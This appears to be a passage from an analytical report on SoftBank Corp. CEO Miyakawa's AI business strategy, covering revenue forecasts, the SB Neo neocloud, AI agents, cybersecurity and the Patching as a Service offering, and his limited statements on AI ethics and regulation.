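At the August briefing, Miyakawa reported some of the results he had promised. Cloud & AI revenue rose 31% in the April-June quarter, and he said he expected growth of about 30% a year to continue, according to Fierce Network's *Cloud, AI revenue jumps 31% in SoftBank Corp's fiscal Q1*. The forecast runs to FY2027, when revenue should reach 430 billion yen, according to Quartr's *SoftBank (9434) Q1 2027 earnings summary* (2026). In May the company had aimed only to double Cloud & AI revenue by FY2030, which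 would take growth of about 15% a year. The May target already looks too low, because if revenue reaches 430 billion yen in FY2027, growth of 6% a year after that would be enough to meet it.

李, in *软银Q1营业利润3023亿日元超预期、净利润承压，AI与云业务预计维持30%增长*, reports a revenue target of about 174 billion yen from AI data centres in Japan over two years, mostly from hosting customers' equipment and supplying computing. This matches the difference between 255.8 billion and 430 billion yen, so it is probably the expected increase. Hosting is close to the low-margin leasing that the company said in May it wanted to move beyond.

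Osamu Akiyama, the chief financial officer, more or less confirmed this to investors the same day. He was aiming for a profit margin of 30% to 40% on Cloud & AI. He said renting out GPUs earned a higher margin than that and Sakai a lower one, because simply leasing a data centre is less profitable, but the two would balance out. According to the *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), a machine transcript with garbled names, he declined to discuss individual customers. A colleague said government-led projects would add revenue from the next quarter. The colleague didn't name the projects, but the state-backed foundation model that a SoftBank-led consortium is developing will need a lot of computing, so some of the revenue may come from taxpayers.

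Akiyama also reported that strategic investments had turned free cash flow negative in the quarter, and that the equity ratio was 18% excluding the financial businesses.

SB Neo was set up in July to run a neocloud in the United States. SoftBank Corp. owns 51% and SoftBank Group 49%. Miyakawa cited strong American demand and SoftBank Group's progress towards securing 10 gigawatts of power as reasons for the venture. The company is considering non-recourse loans, which let the lender claim only the project's assets if the project fails. Miyakawa adds that it would expand as customers place orders, giving priority to long-term contracts.

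This limits the risk, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument. SoftBank Corp. has no network of American base stations to put computers in, and Japan's need for domestic computing is no reason to build abroad. Akiyama conceded that the company had little presence or expertise in the United States and would rely on SoftBank Group's assets. Its own contribution is mainly Infrinia, which is still unproven against CoreWeave and the giants.

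SoftBank Corp. has made one quick profit in America, from a stake in a power company rather than from computing. Between April and June it put $1 billion into the company, SB Energy, to help prepare the neocloud. In July it agreed to sell the stake for a base price of $1.5 billion. Akiyama said the gain might lead SoftBank Corp. to raise its forecast for the year.

### November 2026: second thoughts about America

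SoftBank raised its full-year forecast on 9 November. Revenue for the six months to September rose 11.7% to 3.80 trillion yen, and operating income rose 2.1% to 642 billion yen, according to ケータイ Watch's *ソフトバンク、上半期は増収増益 通期業績予想を上方修正* (2026). These are good results, but they don't yet show that AI infrastructure pays, because 2.1% is far below 10% and the SB Energy sale may account for part of the better forecast.

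The same day, Miyakawa was preparing for American demand for AI data centres to slow and said the company might look for growth in other markets, according to 界面新闻's *软银公司为美国AI数据中心市场可能降温做准备，或转向其他市场寻求增长* (2026). The Democrats had just won the midterm elections, and opposition to data centres was growing. Three months earlier, strong American demand had been his main reason for entering the US market.

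A day later, the parent company, SoftBank Group, reported a net loss of 768 billion yen for the half-year. About 600 billion of that came from its American AI data centre business, according to 佐藤 (2026), in *ソフトバンクGが7680億円の大赤字 AIに巨額投資の孫正義氏だがアメリカでデータセンター建設に逆風*. SoftBank Corp. made a net profit of 365 billion yen over the same six months. But SB Neo is supposed to run on SoftBank Group's American infrastructure, so trouble there could delay it or make it more expensive. Miyakawa had planned to start with a trial-sized installation by March 2027, so he can still change course cheaply.

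## What does he expect AI to become, and what does he say about its risks and regulation?

Miyakawa is building so much computing capacity because he expects AI to end up in almost everything. In October 2024 he told business customers that AI was "the key technology of our time", according to SoftBank Corp.'s *AI Will Drive Value Creation* (2024). He made his most far-reaching forecast at the June 2025 shareholder meeting, where he said AI would match human wisdom, becoming artificial general intelligence (AGI). It would then become artificial superintelligence (ASI), with 10,000 times the intelligence of all humanity.

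Miyakawa was more careful about predicting ASI than AGI. In SoftBank Corp.'s transcript, he says outright that AI will become AGI, but he ends the sentence about ASI with "it is said", without saying by whom. The most likely source is Son, who was at the meeting. Son had used the same figure of 10,000 in 2024, but as his own prediction, which he expected to come true within about ten years. Miyakawa gave no date for either AGI or ASI, so it is hard to see what would prove him wrong. His business plan does not depend on superintelligence, since companies can rent GPUs and buy AI agents whether or not it ever arrives.

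Miyakawa's nearer-term forecasts are about AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks with little instruction. He said in June 2025 that his company had already built agents for departments such as personnel, sales and engineering, and that they would soon start working together on their own. In his New Year message for 2026, he called 2025 the turning point when agents went from experiments to wide use. He expected AI to become part of everyday business and life in 2026, and said the society that coexists with AI was "on the verge of taking shape in earnest", according to Coverager's *SoftBank CEO says society that coexists with AI is near*.

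Six months later he sounded less sure that the public was keeping up. When a shareholder asked about the gap between AI and public awareness of it, Miyakawa said he gives talks on AI around Japan and can feel that his audiences don't really grasp it. He thought cities and the countryside would use AI differently. Cities would use self-driving taxis to make up for a shortage of drivers, while rural areas would use them for older people who have given up their licences, even where the service makes little money. Still, he expected AI to spread as smartphones did, partly because smartphones already include it.

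### AI use among his own staff

Miyakawa often cites his own company as evidence that AI is catching on. Its in-house contests, each with a first prize of 10 million yen, had drawn more than 160,000 ideas by June 2024, and the company filed more than 10,000 patent applications from them. He moved the best ideas into a department that reports directly to him and gave them budgets. Son said at the same meeting that a young salesman from the north-east had won twice in a row, and that Toyota, which he thought was Japan's leader, filed about 6,000 patents a year in all fields (SoftBank Corp.'s transcript).

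The contests show that many employees were willing to think about AI, at least when 10 million yen was on offer. But a patent application does not show that an idea has commercial value, and Miyakawa did not say how many of the ideas had become products that customers paid for.

The same problem affects a bigger number in the 2026 New Year message, the 2.5 million AI agents that employees had made. SoftBank Corp. and its subsidiaries employ tens of thousands of people, so this comes to dozens of agents each. Most of these agents probably don't do regular work. A count of agents used in the past week would be smaller and much more informative.

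In June 2026, Miyakawa told shareholders that he has every employee use GPT daily and that the company monitors this. He said this was turning the staff into a great force for the busy period ahead. He did not say whether the company monitors only how often employees use GPT or also what they type. When daily use is required and monitored, high usage is weak evidence that the tool helps. Figures for time saved or costs cut would be better evidence, but he gave none in that answer.

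Orders from other companies are more convincing, because those customers can refuse. According to the films shown at the shareholder meetings, SoftBank had more than 400 client companies for generative AI in 2024, more than 1,000 orders in 2025 and 1,700 orders by March 2026. This is healthy growth, although the 2024 figure counts companies rather than orders and the totals don't show how large the orders were. It looks more like steady progress than a sudden turning point in 2025.

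### Jobs

When Miyakawa talks about AI and work, he mostly talks about Japan's shortage of workers. In June 2024 he said companies could use AI services to ease the shortage and raise productivity. Two years later he said the robots planned for Sakai would get round the same shortage.

In June 2025 he also showed shareholders what replacing a particular job might look like, playing a film of an AI agent taking calls for a credit card company. The caller couldn't pay for an appliance because the company suspected fraud and had put a hold on the card. The agent asked for the caller's date of birth and PIN and lifted the hold. Miyakawa was especially proud that the agent could cope when the caller interrupted. He said agents could work on people's behalf 24 hours a day and that many customers were already asking about the product.

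He did not say what would happen to the people who answer those calls now. Japan's shortage of workers doesn't guarantee a call-centre employee another job that is as good. He did not forecast at either the 2025 or the 2026 meeting how many jobs AI would remove or create.

He did not discuss whether a criminal could fool the agent shown in the film. A thief with the card, the PIN and the owner's birthday could presumably have persuaded it to lift the hold too. A human operator might make the same mistake, but a criminal can try an automated system far more often.

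### How soon will attackers have the best models?

A year later, in June 2026, Miyakawa did discuss security at length, and cyberattack is the AI risk he has argued in most detail. He said that the owner of a closed model can cut off a criminal who misuses it, but nobody can take back an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. An open model took 33 months to match GPT-3, he said, and people then used such models to mass-produce phishing messages and spam. The same thing happened with images and video, after a shorter wait each time. He predicted that an open equivalent of GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI's security model, would take perhaps five months (SoftBank Corp.'s transcript).

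The first figure depends on which open model he meant. GPT-3 came out in mid-2020, so he was probably counting up to Meta's LLaMA in early 2023. But Meta had already offered researchers OPT-175B, a model built to match GPT-3, in May 2022, about two years after GPT-3. The wait has become shorter by either count, but the drop is smaller if he meant OPT-175B.

The second figure was a guess, which he qualified with "perhaps". *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, estimated how far open models in general were behind closed ones on cybersecurity. Miyakawa was predicting when a match for one particular model would appear, so the estimate can't confirm his prediction, but it does make it plausible, if slightly early. His advice to prepare quickly would be much the same with seven months as with five.

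### Patching as a Service

Miyakawa gave the warning while introducing Patching as a Service, which SoftBank Corp. and OpenAI had announced a week earlier. The service uses OpenAI's most advanced model to look for weaknesses in a company's systems and fix them with patches, small corrections to the software. He said he wanted to protect Japan's critical infrastructure. He also told shareholders that this service and Crystal intelligence were chances for growth on a different level from merely doubling.

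Miyakawa was selling the remedy for the danger he described, and the sooner he said open models would arrive, the stronger his sales pitch was. That is a reason to check his figures, though not to dismiss them. The product is also in tension with his case for national control of data, because it relies on an American company's model to examine the weak points of Japanese infrastructure.

SoftBank Corp. was OpenAI's first customer for the service. Miyakawa said his company faced about 60,000 cyberattacks a month and had not gone down. Even so, the AI found about 10,000 places where an attack could start. He said the company had already dealt with the important ones, and that the trial had proved that AI was an effective defence.

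The trial showed only that the model could find many weaknesses, and a count of weaknesses doesn't show how many an attacker could have used. To test the defence, the company would need to have skilled attackers try to break in before and after the repairs, and Miyakawa did not mention such a test.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

By November he sounded much less confident. At the results briefing on the 9th, he gave more exact versions of the June figures. The company had checked about 700 systems with AI, found about 10,500 weaknesses and spent three months patching them all. It then repeated the check with GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, and found about 35,000. Miyakawa said his company was completely worn out but still applying patches, and he expected the next model to find more, according to 梅林 (2026), in *サイバー攻撃急増で「人の手では対応しきれない」*.

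These numbers support his warning but cast doubt on his remedy. At the summer's pace of about 3,500 patches a month, 35,000 would take ten months. Even Epoch AI's gap of six to seven months is shorter than that, so attackers could have an open model as good as GPT-6 Astra before the company had finished. The company would fix the most dangerous weaknesses first, and the work may get faster. But the service looks more like a permanent expense than a one-time repair, which is better for SoftBank Corp. as a seller than as a user.

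On 7 October an intruder got into IDC Frontier, a SoftBank Corp. subsidiary that sells cloud computing, through a flaw in open-source software that its login system used. The attack stopped or encrypted some of the servers that 495 companies and local governments relied on. SoftBank Corp. had checked and patched the applications it wrote itself, but not this open-source software. Miyakawa apologised and called it deeply regrettable. The group is now checking open-source software too, in an emergency inspection that goes beyond the roughly 1,800 systems it covered before.

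梅林 (2026) reported on the day, in *IDCFクラウドに不正アクセス 東日本の第1リージョンで障害*, that the affected servers were in Shirakawa, Fukushima Prefecture. Miyakawa recommends keeping data in Japan for sensitive work, but doing so did not protect these customers.

He blamed AI for the wider rise in attacks. In 2025 the company had counted about 300 million probes a month, which are attempts to find a way in before attacking. The recent count was 600 to 700 million, up by about 100 million a month since August. Miyakawa said attacks had seemed to him to jump when new open-weight models came out, and mentioned Kimi and Qwen, two Chinese model families with new versions released since about July.

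The timing fits the link he suggested, because if the count rose by 100 million in each of August, September and October, it was probably still close to the 2025 average in July. But closed models were improving over the same months, and attackers may have used those instead. The count of probes doesn't show which model, if any, they used. He presented the link as an impression, and it is best treated as one until someone traces the attacks.

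SoftBank's security team used to investigate anything unusual and hold a meeting before acting. It now cuts the connection first and investigates afterwards, because Miyakawa doubts that people can keep up with the speed of the attacks.

This policy of acting first may already have inconvenienced customers. On 17 October SoftBank Corp. took down My SoftBank, the website where customers manage their phone contracts, after detecting an attempted break-in. The company called the shutdown a safety measure, according to ケータイ Watch's *ソフトバンク、「My SoftBank」など会員向けWebサイトを一時停止 不正アクセスの試みを検知* (2026). An attempted break-in does not prove that the attacker used AI. The outage lasted until 21 October, and some customers had to go to a shop and pay a fee. Miyakawa promised to refund them, according to ケータイ Watch's *My SoftBank一時停止めぐり、ソフトバンク宮川社長「店舗手数料は返金・見直しする」* (2026). Acting first may still be the right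 policy, since a false alarm usually does less harm than a successful attack.

### Copyright, ethics and regulation

Miyakawa has said far less about the rules for AI. When a shareholder asked about copyright at the June 2025 meeting, he said that using illustrations or voices without permission unfairly infringed creators' rights, went against the company's ethics and would hold back the spread of AI. He said SoftBank Corp. trained its generative AI in line with copyright law, would follow its AI ethics policy and would aim for fair and responsible use.

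A company can keep the promise to follow the law and still use work whose creators never agreed to it. Japanese copyright law lets developers train AI on protected works without permission in many cases, as long as they don't unreasonably harm the owners' interests. Miyakawa did not say whether his company asks creators first or what it does if they object.

He has also mentioned privacy and unequal access. In June 2024 he said that counting people with security cameras always raised privacy concerns, and that the company was testing radio waves at its headquarters instead. He also warned that people without a network connection would be at a disadvantage in a society full of AI. His answer was to extend coverage with satellites and flying base stations. The company also runs about a million free smartphone class sessions a year. As with cyberattacks, he tends to bring up problems that SoftBank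 Corp. is already working on.

The company's formal commitments go further than his own remarks. In the opening message of SoftBank Corp.'s *AI Ethics and Governance*, the chief AI governance officer writes that companies must take responsibility for AI's effects as well as promote its use. The company also filed a *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), which describes how it identifies and manages AI risks. Any organisation that develops or supplies advanced AI can file a report under this scheme, describing its own practices. Both documents are evidence of company policy, but neither shows what Miyakawa himself thinks the law should require.

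There is little evidence of Miyakawa's views on AI regulation. Japan's parliament passed its first general AI law in May 2025, about a month before that year's shareholder meeting. He did not mention the law or call for tighter or looser rules at that meeting or the 2026 one, though he may have given his views elsewhere.

In June 2025 Miyakawa described an artificial superintelligence (ASI) 10,000 times as intelligent as humanity, then went straight to the infrastructure his company would supply. He did not discuss who would control such a system, or whether anyone could.

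AI now finds the weaknesses in SoftBank Corp.'s systems, and software applies the patches automatically, but employees still check that each system works properly afterwards. In his clearest recent statement about human oversight, Miyakawa said in November that he wants this check automated too by the end of March 2027. That is understandable with 35,000 weaknesses to fix, but a bad patch can take down a system just as an attacker can, and the employees' check is there to catch it.
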